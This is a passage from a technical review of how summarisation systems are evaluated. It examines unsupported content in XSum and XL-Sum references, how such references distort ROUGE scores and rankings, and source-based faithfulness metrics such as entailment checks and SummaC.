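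XL-Sum looks much cleaner than XSum in the table, but Guo and colleagues found no significant improvement when they scored the references in both datasets with three automatic measures of faithfulness. The measures were BERTScore with the article in place of the reference, the probability that a language model would produce the summary from the article, and a check of whether the article supported each grammatical link between words in the summary. All three gave CNN/DailyMail much higher scores, which Guo and colleagues attributed to its low level of abstraction.

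### The mFACE audit

People can check only a small sample of a million pairs. In *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation* (mFACE), Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022) checked XL-Sum's whole training set with an *entailment model*, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. To build it, they trained a large multilingual language model on labelled examples of entailment, most of them in English. The model scored each summary from 0 to 1 on whether it followed from its article, and they counted a score above 0.5 as support.

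The model classed 41.37% of the summaries as supported, averaged across languages with equal weight. The share was 60.00% for English and ranged from 28.29% for Punjabi to 68.96% for Japanese. According to the paper's text, it was above half in only three languages, but the table shows seven: English, Japanese, Indonesian, Nepali, Tamil and Chinese in both scripts, counted separately. English supplies over a quarter of the pairs, and weighting every pair equally raises the supported share to about 47%.

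Aharoni and colleagues called these numbers "strikingly low" and suggested two explanations. The text at the top of a news page may be only loosely related to the article because it contains clickbait or extra details. Or the classifier may make more mistakes on BBC articles than on the texts used to test it. In those tests, it was 90% accurate across 15 languages on a standard entailment benchmark, but it had no labelled training examples for 32 of the 45 language versions in XL-Sum.

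Their human ratings show that the doubts about the classifier were justified, although it was not too harsh. Three bilingual raters judged whether all the information in a summary was "fully attributable to the article", for 100 articles per language. On average, they said yes for only 31% of the references. Their figures for individual languages often differed greatly from both the classifier's and those of XL-Sum's own annotators. The table gives the share of references without unsupported content according to each method. For XL-Sum's annotators, this is 100% minus the last column of the previous table.

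| Language | XL-Sum's annotators | mFACE entailment model | mFACE raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63% | 60% | 30% |
| Hindi | 69% | 44% | 37% |
| Bengali | 73% | 49% | 61% |
| Arabic | 75% | 45% | 14% |
| Indonesian | 72% | 52% | 14% |
| Japanese | not tested | 69% | 7% |

The classifier scored Japanese highest of all the languages, but the raters scored it lowest. The classifier's scores are therefore poor evidence about which languages have the best references, even if the overall average is roughly right.

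The paper's conclusion also says that the annotators found summaries to be fully faithful 52% of the time on average. The appendix shows that this is the average for one model's outputs, not for the dataset. The team had trained that model only on pairs that passed the entailment test. The figure for the references is 31%, lower than for any of the rated models.

The raters called only 27% of the references good summaries. The instructions defined a good summary as one that captures the important information and presents it accurately, so some of the other 73% may have captured the main point but failed because of an unsupported detail.

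### Unsupported content in XSum

The most detailed human audit is of XSum. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 articles from its test set and had three trained annotators check each article's reference summary and the outputs of four summarisation systems, marking the exact words that the article didn't support.

They sorted the marked words into two kinds. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents information in the article, and an *extrinsic* one adds information that isn't there. Of the reference summaries, 73.1% had an extrinsic hallucination, 7.4% had an intrinsic one, and 76.9% had at least one of the two. The remaining 23.1% were faithful. The references were about as unfaithful as the systems' outputs, of which 73.1% to 79.3% had unsupported content, but the systems had many more intrinsic hallucinations,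 at 17% to 20%.

One reference says that an election for mayor of London took place in 2016, which is an extrinsic hallucination because the article never gives the year. As an example of an intrinsic hallucination, Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions both Barack Obama and the office of the president without saying that he held it. A journalist who writes "President Obama" has combined the two from memory. This is a strict standard, and most readers wouldn't consider "President Obama" an error.

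The same study tested an early entailment model, which classed 20.0% of the references as contradicting their articles, while people found misrepresentation of any kind in only 7.4%. Across the systems' summaries, the model's scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at 0.43. That is much better than ROUGE-1's 0.20, but too weak to rely on when judging a single summary. The mFACE model is larger and newer, so this is only indirect evidence about its accuracy.

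### Why the rates differ

Some of the variation comes from the rule for combining the annotators' answers. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of noticing an unsupported detail, independently of the others. If only one of two annotators has to notice it, as in XL-Sum's evaluation, the detail counts 91% of the time. If all three have to mark the same word, as in the study by Maynez and colleagues, it counts only 34% of the time. Averaging over three raters, as for the mFACE figure, would give 70%.

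The 76.9% for XSum is more striking than it looks because it was measured under the strictest of these rules. Hasan and colleagues used the most inclusive rule and got a similar figure for XSum, 71.74%. Two teams using different methods thus found that most XSum references contain unsupported content.

The definitions also differ. XL-Sum's annotators looked for inconsistency with the article and found none in XSum, while Maynez and colleagues' annotators looked for misrepresentation and found it in 7.4% of cases. Both findings can be right, because a detail such as "President Obama" can go beyond the article without contradicting it. Estimates also depend on whether annotators accept an inference that any informed reader would make.

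All these rates count summaries rather than claims, and a single unsupported word is enough for a summary to be counted. A reference that adds only "Joe" therefore counts the same as one that adds an entire event. Counting this way matters less when comparing two sets of BBC openings, which are similar in length, than when comparing either with CNN/DailyMail, whose references are several sentences long, so they have more chances to include an unsupported word.

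None of this explains the gap between the two human audits of XL-Sum. Hasan and colleagues' rule should have led them to find a higher rate of unsupported content than the mFACE raters did, but in Arabic they found 25% and the mFACE raters found 86%. They weren't lenient about small details either, since much of the unsupported content they reported was first names and job titles. The two teams drew different samples, possibly from different versions of the dataset, and their annotators may have understood the task differently. Both teams took some care. Most of Hasan and colleagues' agreement scores were between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect, and the mFACE raters had to pass a 25-question test.

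The 37% for English is best treated as a low estimate. The mFACE raters' result is close to the rate for XSum, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues finding no significant difference between the two datasets.

### References that miss the point or aren't summaries

Some references miss the article's main point, whether or not they are faithful. In XL-Sum's own evaluation, 15% of the Spanish summaries and 12% of the Portuguese ones failed to convey what the article was about. The annotators reported that most of these came from opinion pieces and blog posts, which often open with an introduction rather than a summary.

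Urlana and colleagues found much worse results in Telugu. Their three raters scored 200 XL-Sum pairs from 0 to 4 on relevance, readability and creativity (how much the summary uses its own wording). Readability averaged 3.5, but relevance averaged only 1, the score for a summary that covers 10% to 40% of the relevant information. Only four of the 200 pairs scored 3 or more on all three measures.

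These scores reflect a different idea of what a summary is. Urlana and colleagues wanted summaries to include nearly all the relevant information, and those in their own dataset average 50 words for articles of about 120. A BBC opening of one or two sentences could rarely do well by that standard. Their automatic filters rejected 92% of the Telugu pairs solely because the summary was more than 80% shorter than the article. The results therefore don't show that only 2% of the Telugu references are usable.

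Some of the faults they found are serious. Seventeen Telugu articles have the same "summary", a line that means "Read these too:". It was presumably in bold near the top of the page, so it satisfied the extraction rules. The filters removed 141 Telugu pairs because of duplicate summaries, along with 698 in Hindi, 465 in Marathi and 59 in Gujarati. These made up 3.4% of the Marathi pairs and about 1% or less of the pairs in each of the other three languages.

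Other scraped datasets contain similar stray text. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) found references in CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom, another news dataset, that contained links to other articles, placeholder text or raw web code. One summary about the footballer Michael Carrick ends with "READ: Carrick and Man United team-mates enjoy second Christmas party." Such problems affected about 3% of Newsroom. In CNN/DailyMail, they affected 0.47% of the training set but 4.19% of the test set, which researchers use to compare systems.

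Unsupported content is more common than debris. In samples from three datasets, *How well do you know your summarization datasets?* (2021) counted the summaries that were incomplete, contained a name missing from the article, or made a claim the article didn't support. These made up 55% of the XSum sample, 44.5% of the sample from Gigaword, which uses headlines as summaries, and 18% of the CNN/DailyMail sample. Hasan and colleagues' evaluation also found a higher rate in XSum than in CNN/DailyMail, though its rates for both were higher than these.

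The problem extends beyond news pages and beyond summaries in the article's own language:

- **Scientific papers.** The usual reference is the paper's abstract. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022) checked 743 references from a dataset of papers and found that in more than 15% of them, errors affected at least half of the text and made it unreadable.
- **Sets of news articles and computer code.** In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023), annotators found human-written references for both tasks notably less faithful than summaries by language models. Most of the difference seemed to come from information that wasn't in the source.
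- **Summaries in another language.** When people checked references written in a different language from the article, they found at least one factual error in over 27%. Translation can introduce errors of its own.

### Is added background knowledge a fault?

Researchers disagree about whether a true detail that isn't in the article is a fault. Maynez and colleagues argued that it needn't be, and would accept additions that improve the summary and are true given the article and relevant background knowledge. People naturally draw on what they know when they summarise something in their own words, and a sports report is better if its writer understands the game. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise says that correct additions could lead to better summaries.

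Guo and colleagues took the stricter view that a summary's content must come from its source. They argued that the openings of news articles have a different purpose, which includes attracting readers, so a model trained on them learns to write pitches instead of summaries. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats anything without a basis in the input as undesirable in faithful summarisation. Strictness has practical value in fields such as scientific summarisation, where *Less is More* (2026) points out that an unsupported conclusion can change how readers interpret a finding.

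The argument for tolerating details that are missing from the article is convincing when we judge whether a summary serves its readers. Someone reading about the president-elect loses nothing by learning that his first name is Joe. The argument is much weaker when the summary is used as a reference for scoring software, because a reference should include only what a system could work out from the article.

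The demand is more unreasonable for some details than for others. Any competent language model can spell out "NHS" from general knowledge, but it can reliably state that Archibald won her race in Paris only if it learned this from its training data. Hasan and colleagues suggested that pretrained models may do so well on abstractive summarisation because they can use outside information from their training. If so, a high score partly reflects that information, and the advantage disappears for recent events and little-known people.

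A system that learns to add details that aren't in the article, but lacks the human writer's knowledge, will add false ones. Maynez and colleagues found that the most faithful of their four systems, which was built on BERT, put unsupported content in 73.1% of its summaries. All three annotators agreed that this content was true in only 7.8% of all its summaries, or about one in nine of those with additions. Current models contain far more factual knowledge, so their additions would presumably be true more often, but they can still only guess at a local detail that never appeared in their training data.

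Even the tolerant view requires the additions to be true. Maynez and colleagues didn't fact-check the references because they assumed that BBC journalists had their facts right, which is reasonable for most news reports.

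## How do poor references distort scores and rankings?

Most XSum references, and at least a third of the English ones in XL-Sum, contain information that a system can't get from the article, so even a perfect summary would lose points when scored against them. The ranking doesn't change if every system loses the same number of points, but some systems can recover part of the loss by writing what a journalist would probably have written.

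### Random and systematic noise

Suppose two systems, A and B, summarise the same $n$ articles. The difference between their average scores has three parts:

$$\bar s_A - \bar s_B = (q_A - q_B) + (b_A - b_B) + \bar e$$

Here $q$ is the average score a system would get with ideal references, $b$ is the average number of points it gains or loses because of faults in the real ones, and $\bar e$ is the random error, averaged over the articles.

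Random noise, such as one reference happening to use A's wording and the next B's, ends up in $\bar e$. If this noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on a single article, then $\bar e$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma$ at 15 ROUGE points, that is 1.5 points for 100 articles and 0.15 for 10,000. Faults that lower both systems' scores equally, such as a stray "Read these too:" in place of a summary, cancel out of the difference.

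Systematic noise, the middle term, doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. Suppose B would score one point below A against ideal references but gains two points against the actual ones by adding dates and places as journalists do. B then leads by about one point. On 100 articles that lead could easily be chance, but on 10,000 it looks conclusive, so a larger test set only makes researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

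Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, similarly describe human ratings as right on average but highly variable, and metrics as biased but less variable. A metric can therefore be the better guide when researchers have only a few human judgements or when two systems are close in quality, and Wei and Jia found both cases in machine translation. Their argument is a fair defence of metrics whose bias is small or similar across systems, but it is weaker for summaries scored against scraped references, where the bias can be large and differ between systems.

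Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found a sign of such a bias when they compared two models that summarise on instruction. One was a version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. The other was T0, whose training data included the references of three of the four test datasets:

| Test data | References in T0's training data? | T0, ROUGE-L | GPT-3, ROUGE-L |
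|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Yes | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| DailyMail | Yes | 34.0 | 28.1 |
| XSum | Yes | 35.8 | 20.6 |
| Newsroom | No | 21.4 | 22.2 |

T0 was well ahead on the three datasets it had trained on and slightly behind on the fourth. Its lead was largest on XSum, which has the noisiest references. But a model trained on references also learns their length, phrasing and choice of content, and XSum's one-sentence summaries have a distinctive style. The scores can't show how much of T0's lead comes from learning these legitimate features and how much comes from learning to add unsupported details.

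### When guessing pays

A simple model shows when a system gains by guessing. Take a reference of $N$ words, of which a share $u$ is unsupported. A cautious candidate gives only the supported part, so it has $(1-u)N$ words and they all match. Its ROUGE-1 F1 is

$$F_{\text{cautious}} = \frac{2(1-u)N}{N + (1-u)N} = \frac{2(1-u)}{2-u}$$

A guessing candidate also fills in the other $uN$ words, and each of them matches with probability $g$. It has $N$ words, like the reference, so its expected F1 is its expected share of matching words:

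$$F_{\text{guess}} = (1-u) + ug = 1 - u(1-g)$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that guessing wins when

$$g > \frac{1-u}{2-u}$$

If 30% of the reference is unsupported ($u = 0.3$), the threshold is 0.7/1.7, or 0.41. It falls from 0.47 when $u$ is 0.1 to 0.33 when $u$ is 0.5, so guessing becomes easier to justify as the references get worse. Under recall alone, the guesser scores $1-u+ug$, which is higher than the cautious candidate's $1-u$ for any $g$ above zero, while under precision alone guessing never raises the score.

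The model assumes that both candidates reproduce the supported part word for word, that the guess is as long as the part it replaces, and that the guessed words match nothing else in the reference. $g$ is the chance of matching a word, not of being right. In this invented reference, the last three words don't follow from the article: "Councillors have approved plans for a library on Mill Street."

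| Candidate's ending | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "… a library." | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| "… a library on Mill Street." | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "… a library on High Street." | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| "… a library near Harbour Road." | 0.70 | 0.67 |

ROUGE-1 scores a candidate that names the wrong street higher than one that omits the street, because "on" and "Street" still match the reference. ROUGE-2 slightly favours the candidate that omits it. BERTScore probably penalises the wrong street even less, as with the wrong price for the visitor centre.

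Real candidates don't reproduce the supported part word for word, and this lowers the threshold at which added words raise the score. Suppose a candidate has $m$ matching words, and it and the reference have $S$ words in total, so that its F1 is $2m/S$. If it adds $k$ words and a share $g$ of them match, its F1 becomes $2(m+gk)/(S+k)$, which is higher whenever $g$ is greater than $m/S$, or half the current F1. The best English XL-Sum system that Rafi and colleagues reported averages 0.39 on ROUGE-1. For a summary with that score, adding words raises F1 if more than about one in five of them match, and common words like "in" and "the" could supply many of those matches.

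Systems also differ in how well they guess what a reference contains. A system trained on BBC openings learns which details usually appear there, and one that memorised a reference during training could reproduce its unsupported details almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues think many language models probably have CNN/DailyMail and XSum in their training data.

### A gain in faithfulness that lowered ROUGE

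If guessing raises ROUGE on noisy references, a system that guesses less should score lower. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of this. As a language model writes a summary, a small entailment model estimates, for each likely next word, the probability that the article supports the summary so far with that word added. If the probability is below one half, the method makes that word less likely to be chosen. In one example, this leads the language model to call a former goalkeeper "Nicky" instead of "Jeremy", a name the article doesn't support.

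The team applied the method to three Llama models on 2,500 articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. They measured faithfulness as the percentage of a summary's sentences that the article supports according to a separate entailment model, MiniCheck. Each cell gives the score without the method and then with it:

| Model size (parameters) | XSum, faithfulness | XSum, ROUGE-L | CNN/DailyMail, faithfulness | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L |
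|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 66.7 → 74.8 | 14.4 → 13.6 | 71.7 → 79.2 | 18.9 → 19.8 |
| 3 billion | 76.2 → 82.4 | 14.3 → 14.1 | 80.1 → 85.8 | 18.9 → 19.0 |
| 8 billion | 81.5 → 87.0 | 14.9 → 14.5 | 87.9 → 90.8 | 19.0 → 18.9 |

Faithfulness rose in all six cases. ROUGE-L fell for every model on XSum, while on CNN/DailyMail it rose for the smallest model and hardly changed for the other two. Harary and colleagues attribute this difference to the references. Those in CNN/DailyMail are mostly faithful, so removing a hallucination brings a summary closer to them, whereas those in XSum often contain unsupported details themselves.

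The ROUGE-L averages have a standard error of about 0.1, so the falls of 0.8 and 0.4 are unlikely to be due to chance, though the fall of 0.2 could be. The team also ran two older methods on the smallest model. One of them, context-aware decoding, makes a model rely more on the article and less on what it learned in training. It improved faithfulness by three to four points on both datasets. Its ROUGE-L scores followed the same pattern with larger changes, falling from 14.4 to 12.4 on XSum and rising from 18.9 to 20.4 on CNN/DailyMail.

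The other method completes the whole summary for each possible next word and then checks the result for faithfulness. It lowered ROUGE-L on both datasets, so interfering with a model's choice of words can lower the score for reasons unrelated to the references. Other researchers have run a cleaner test by corrupting the references on purpose and leaving the summaries unchanged. Still, anyone who used ROUGE-L on XSum to choose between these versions of the smallest model would have chosen the least faithful one.

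### How much depends on which reference researchers use

Good references add noise too, because another competent writer would have summarized the same document differently. Casola and colleagues measured this on three datasets with several human summaries per document. SummEval has 100 news articles with 11 references each, GUMSum has 48 documents from 12 genres with five references each, and DUC2004 has 489 news articles, most with four references of up to 75 characters.

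They first scored each human reference against the others for the same document. The average ROUGE-L was 28.5 on SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum and 24.9 on DUC2004. Such low scores for human summaries cast doubt on the idea that closeness to a human summary indicates quality. *Not too long do read* (2025) found even less overlap between researchers' short summaries of the same scientific paper, at about 22 ROUGE-L. Those human summaries still scored higher than language models' summaries, so ROUGE-L does capture some of what human writers have in common.

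The team then tested how far the choice of reference affects the ranking of systems. They picked one reference at random for each document, scored every system against this set and ranked the systems. They did this 100 times and compared the resulting rankings in pairs using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A value of 0.5 therefore means that two rankings agree on three quarters of the pairs. The averages were:

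| Metric | SummEval, 20 systems | GUMSum, 4 systems | DUC2004, 4 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| METEOR (also matches synonyms and word stems) | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT (a language model trained on human ratings) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On SummEval, switching between two equally legitimate sets of references reversed ROUGE-1's ordering of roughly a quarter of the system pairs. In the worst case, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.06, so they were essentially unrelated.

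Using more references per document makes ROUGE more stable. Researchers can take either the highest score across the references or the average. On SummEval, the highest score needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. The average did better, and for ROUGE-L it was more stable than BERTScore once both used more than three references.

BERTScore's advantage disappeared on GUMSum, where its rankings were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.17, probably because the systems were almost tied. With all five references, the four language models' BERTScores ranged only from 90.2 to 90.4, so a small change in the references could reorder them. Their ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 43.5 to 47.0. The GUMSum and DUC2004 correlations are rough because four systems form only six pairs, so a single swap changes the correlation by a third. BLEURT was the only metric in the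 table with correlations above 0.8 on all three datasets.

Much of this instability is random noise, so rankings on thousands of XSum or XL-Sum articles should be more stable than rankings on 48 or 100 documents. DUC2004, the largest of the three datasets, was the most stable for most metrics, although Casola and colleagues attribute this to its very short summaries. But their procedure mixes references by different writers. Adding more articles or replacing one BBC opening with another wouldn't remove the habits that BBC openings share.

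### When the outputs are better than the reference

SummEval also includes the original CNN/DailyMail highlights, which researchers normally use as the reference. Casola and colleagues instead treated them as a candidate and scored them against ten summaries that people had written to serve as references. On the word-overlap metrics, the highlights scored below all the systems in all cases but one. BERTScore placed them higher, close to the language models. Low overlap doesn't prove that a summary is bad, but human raters had also judged the highlights poor years earlier.

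The first large demonstration used Reddit posts, whose writers often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed people pairs of summaries and asked which was better. They trained a *reward model* on about 65,000 of these comparisons to predict people's choices, then trained GPT-3-style models to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

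Raters preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the authors' reference summaries in 61% of cases. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43%. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of the gain, but raters still preferred the summaries of one with 6.7 billion parameters about 65% of the time after a correction for length. On CNN/DailyMail, raters even preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary.

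The same study found that ROUGE agreed with raters less often as the outputs improved. When raters compared two summaries by the models that had learned from references, ROUGE agreed with their choice about 57% of the time. For two summaries by a feedback-trained model, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The reward model still agreed with the raters on 62% of such pairs.

Two years later, Goyal and colleagues asked people to choose the best and worst of three summaries for each of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022. The summaries came from GPT-3, T0 and BRIO, which was trained specifically on each dataset's references and was one of the highest-scoring systems of the time. By majority vote, the raters chose GPT-3's summary as the best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones, and BRIO's for 36% and 20%. But on older test articles, which had references, BRIO's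 ROUGE-L was 6.7 points higher than GPT-3's on CNN and 20.4 points higher on XSum.

Earlier work had treated differences of five ROUGE points or more as reliable, so a gap of that size would normally be enough to decide which system was better. However, the three raters unanimously chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles. They also didn't rate the references, so the study shows that their preferences among the systems differed from the ROUGE ranking, but not that GPT-3's summaries were better than the journalists'.

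*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) did include the references in its human evaluation. For 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum, three raters marked each summary as faithful or not and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. On XSum, only 37% of the references were rated faithful, compared with 97% of the summaries by an instruction-trained version of GPT-3, and the references averaged 3.00 for relevance, compared with 4.28 for GPT-3. On CNN/DailyMail, 84% of the references were rated faithful, compared with 99% of GPT-3's summaries.

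The references could also make a good model worse. When the prompt for GPT-3 included five XSum references as examples, its faithfulness fell from 97% to 77%.

The team paid six freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each dataset, to find out whether GPT-3 had outperformed human writers or just the summaries scraped as references. Raters judged 93% of a sample of the freelancers' summaries faithful. In direct comparisons, they preferred the freelancers and GPT-3 about equally often, though agreement between raters was close to zero. Most of GPT-3's lead over the references therefore came from the references' poor quality.

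The models in these three studies are outdated, but later work with newer models supports the distinction between scraped and purpose-written references. In Casola and colleagues' ratings of GUMSum, whose references follow detailed guidelines, human and machine summaries scored about the same on consistency and relevance. The raters also picked the best and worst of nine summaries per document, so each summary had an 11% chance of being picked as best at random. They picked Claude 3.5's summary as best in 17% of cases, GPT-4o's in 11%, and each human summary in 9% on average. They picked Llama's as worst in 20% of cases, twice the rate for human summaries.

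Studies from 2026 point in different directions:

- **Clinical literature.** In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), human-written summaries scored slightly higher overall than those of three language models, and 52% of responses ranked them first.
- **Research abstracts.** Readers in *LLM or Human?* (2026) chose abstracts that a language model had edited 45% of the time. Purely human and purely machine-written versions each got 27% to 28%.
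- **CNN/DailyMail.** *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) tested a method that builds a summary from sentences in several machine-written drafts. It had less overlap with the references than the model's ordinary output, but raters preferred it in 61 of 100 blind comparisons and the ordinary output in 26.

In the largest of the recent tests, by Liu and colleagues, human summaries beat frontier models in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Three raters ranked the summaries of each of 1,820 documents. The references, such as editors' synopses of web novels, were much closer to the freelancers' work than to scraped highlights.

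Another explanation for the earlier results, from Liu and colleagues, is that a single overall judgement gives too much weight to smooth writing. This can't fully explain them, because Liu and colleagues' own win rates also come from overall rankings, although their raters scored each quality separately too. Differences in the references and in the difficulty of the texts seem at least as important.

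LLM judges are a poor way to settle the matter. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small language models choose between human and machine summaries from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum, a set of how-to articles. The judges rarely chose the human summary, even when the alternative came from a model with only a billion parameters. Nearly all of them favored machine summaries most strongly when the two texts shared few words.

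Fang and colleagues interpret this as bias, but they had no human ratings of the same pairs, and some of the CNN/DailyMail references may have been the worse summaries. The preference also isn't universal. Liu and colleagues used five frontier models as judges and excluded each model's verdicts on its own summaries. The judges ranked the human summary higher in 70% to 95% of cases.

### Why distance from a worse text can't rank better ones

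A reference-based metric measures how far a candidate is from the reference, but not whether the difference is an improvement. Suppose we could place summaries on a quality scale from 0 to 10, with the reference at 5. The metric would correctly rank a candidate at 4 above one at 3, because the 4 is closer to the reference. But for the same reason it would rank a candidate at 6 above one at 8, even though the 8 is better.

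Suppose an article reports that a bridge will close for eight weeks from next Monday, but the reference wrongly says "The bridge will close for six weeks from next Monday." Candidate A matches the reference except that it correctly says "eight weeks". Candidate B keeps "six weeks" and also changes "Monday" to "Friday". A has no errors and B has two, but each differs from the reference by one word in ten, so both get a ROUGE-1 score of 0.90. ROUGE-2 ranks B higher, with 0.89 to A's 0.78, because changing a word in the middle of a sentence breaks two word pairs, while changing the last word breaks only one. Real summaries differ in many ways at once, so the ranking doesn't usually reverse this neatly.

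A reference can be worse than the candidates in one respect and good in another. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues compared system-level ROUGE-L scores with human ratings for each quality separately:

| Dataset and quality | Human rating of the references | ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings of the systems |
|---|---|---|
| XSum, faithfulness | 0.37 out of 1 | −0.27 |
| XSum, relevance | 3.00 out of 5 | 0.30 |
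| XSum, coherence | 4.13 out of 5 | 0.71 |
| CNN/DailyMail, faithfulness | 0.84 out of 1 | 0.54 |
| CNN/DailyMail, coherence | 3.20 out of 5 | 0.48 |
| CNN/DailyMail, relevance | 3.94 out of 5 | 0.72 |

Within each dataset, ROUGE-L followed human ratings more closely on whichever quality, coherence or relevance, the references were rated higher for. On XSum, its correlation with faithfulness was slightly negative, so systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be less faithful. BERTScore's correlation with faithfulness was also negative, at −0.23. When the team replaced XSum's references with the freelancers' summaries and scored the same systems again, the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness became clearly positive. Only the references had changed, so the original references had caused the negative correlation.

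A more accurate measure of similarity wouldn't fix this, because only the article shows whether the bridge will close for six weeks or eight.

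## How can a summary be scored against its source?

A source-based metric compares the summary with the article, so faults in a reference can't affect the score. In the bridge example, a good metric would accept "eight weeks" and reject "six weeks", because the article gives the length of the closure. In *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) point out that summarisation differs in this way from open question answering, where researchers need a separate correct answer before they can check anything.

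Comparing a summary with its source can measure *support*, also called faithfulness, or *coverage*, the main part of relevance. Coverage is how much of the article's important content the summary includes. In principle, anyone can settle a question of support by reading the article, but coverage also depends on who will read the summary. If an article reports that a bridge will close, a commuter wants to know when, while an engineer wants to know what is wrong with it.

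Support from the source is also different from truth. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that when question-answering labels count everything missing from a reference answer as a hallucination, most of the labelling errors are correct answers marked as hallucinations. It exempts summarisation from this criticism because the goal there is often faithfulness to the source.

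### Similarity to the source

The simplest method is to run a reference-based metric with the source article in place of the reference. Bao, Tu and colleagues (2022) tried this in *DocAsRef* with ROUGE, BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore, another metric based on embeddings. BERTScore's precision then roughly measures how well the article supports the summary. Its recall roughly measures how much of the article the summary covers, treating every word of the article as equally important.

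The team measured summary-level correlations with human ratings on SummEval and on Newsroom. Each cell gives the correlation with the reference as the standard and then with the article:

| Metric | SummEval, consistency | SummEval, relevance | Newsroom, informativeness | Newsroom, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.09 → 0.31 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.15 → 0.69 | 0.17 → 0.62 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.01 → 0.32 | 0.21 → 0.38 | −0.03 → 0.61 | 0.01 → 0.59 |
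| BERTScore recall | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.34 | 0.32 → 0.75 | 0.29 → 0.66 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.13 | 0.11 → 0.74 | 0.13 → 0.64 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.12 → 0.29 | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.04 → 0.75 | 0.06 → 0.64 |

BERTScore's F1 and precision improved on both datasets, for coherence and fluency as well as for the qualities in the table. ROUGE improved a lot on Newsroom but became worse at predicting relevance on SummEval. Bao and colleagues also used a third dataset, TAC 2010, where each summary covers ten articles, but only to compare BERTScore with other source-based metrics. The best version of BERTScore had a correlation of 0.54 with the Pyramid score, compared with 0.49 for the best of the other metrics.

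The Newsroom gains are so large partly because the starting point was so low. Bao and colleagues explain that a Newsroom reference can be as short as one sentence. Such a reference covers little of the article, so most of what a longer summary gets right has nothing to match.

Short references don't explain why the new correlations are so high. Recall against the article rises whenever a summary repeats another of the article's words, so ROUGE-1 recall largely measures how much a system copied. If that measure alone reaches a correlation of 0.74, Newsroom is probably an easy test. It has ratings for only seven systems, which differed clearly in quality. The appendix also lists higher correlations for some metrics when they use references, such as 0.32 instead of 0.11 between ROUGE-1 and informativeness, so the gain may be smaller than the main results suggest. SummEval's systems are more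 alike, so its smaller gains are the better guide.

Similarity metrics take little compute. Each word-level metric scored all of SummEval in about five minutes on one graphics card. Switching BERTScore to a language model with extra training on entailment raised its correlation with consistency to 0.40. Two LLM judges based on GPT-3.5 had similar correlations, 0.39 and 0.43.

Scoring a summary against its source, like scoring it against a reference, typically errs by accepting false statements on the right subject. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) warns that low-compute methods can miss hallucinations that stay on the source's topic, and giving more weight to the article's distinctive words doesn't change that.

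### Entailment

An entailment model measures more directly whether the article supports the summary. It takes the article as the *premise* and the summary as the *hypothesis*, and estimates the probabilities that the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The probability that it follows is the faithfulness score, which measures only support.

Early attempts worked poorly. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the problem to a mismatch in length. The models had learned from pairs of single sentences, but researchers were giving them whole articles. SummaC splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair. In its simplest version, each summary sentence gets the score of the article sentence that supports it best, and the metric averages these scores. For article sentences $d_i$ and summary sentences $s_1,\dots,s_J$:

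$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_i\, P(s_j \text{ follows from } d_i)$$

A more accurate version replaces the maximum with a small trained component that uses all the scores for a summary sentence. It reached a *balanced accuracy* of 74.4% on six datasets, five percentage points higher than earlier methods. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported summaries that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

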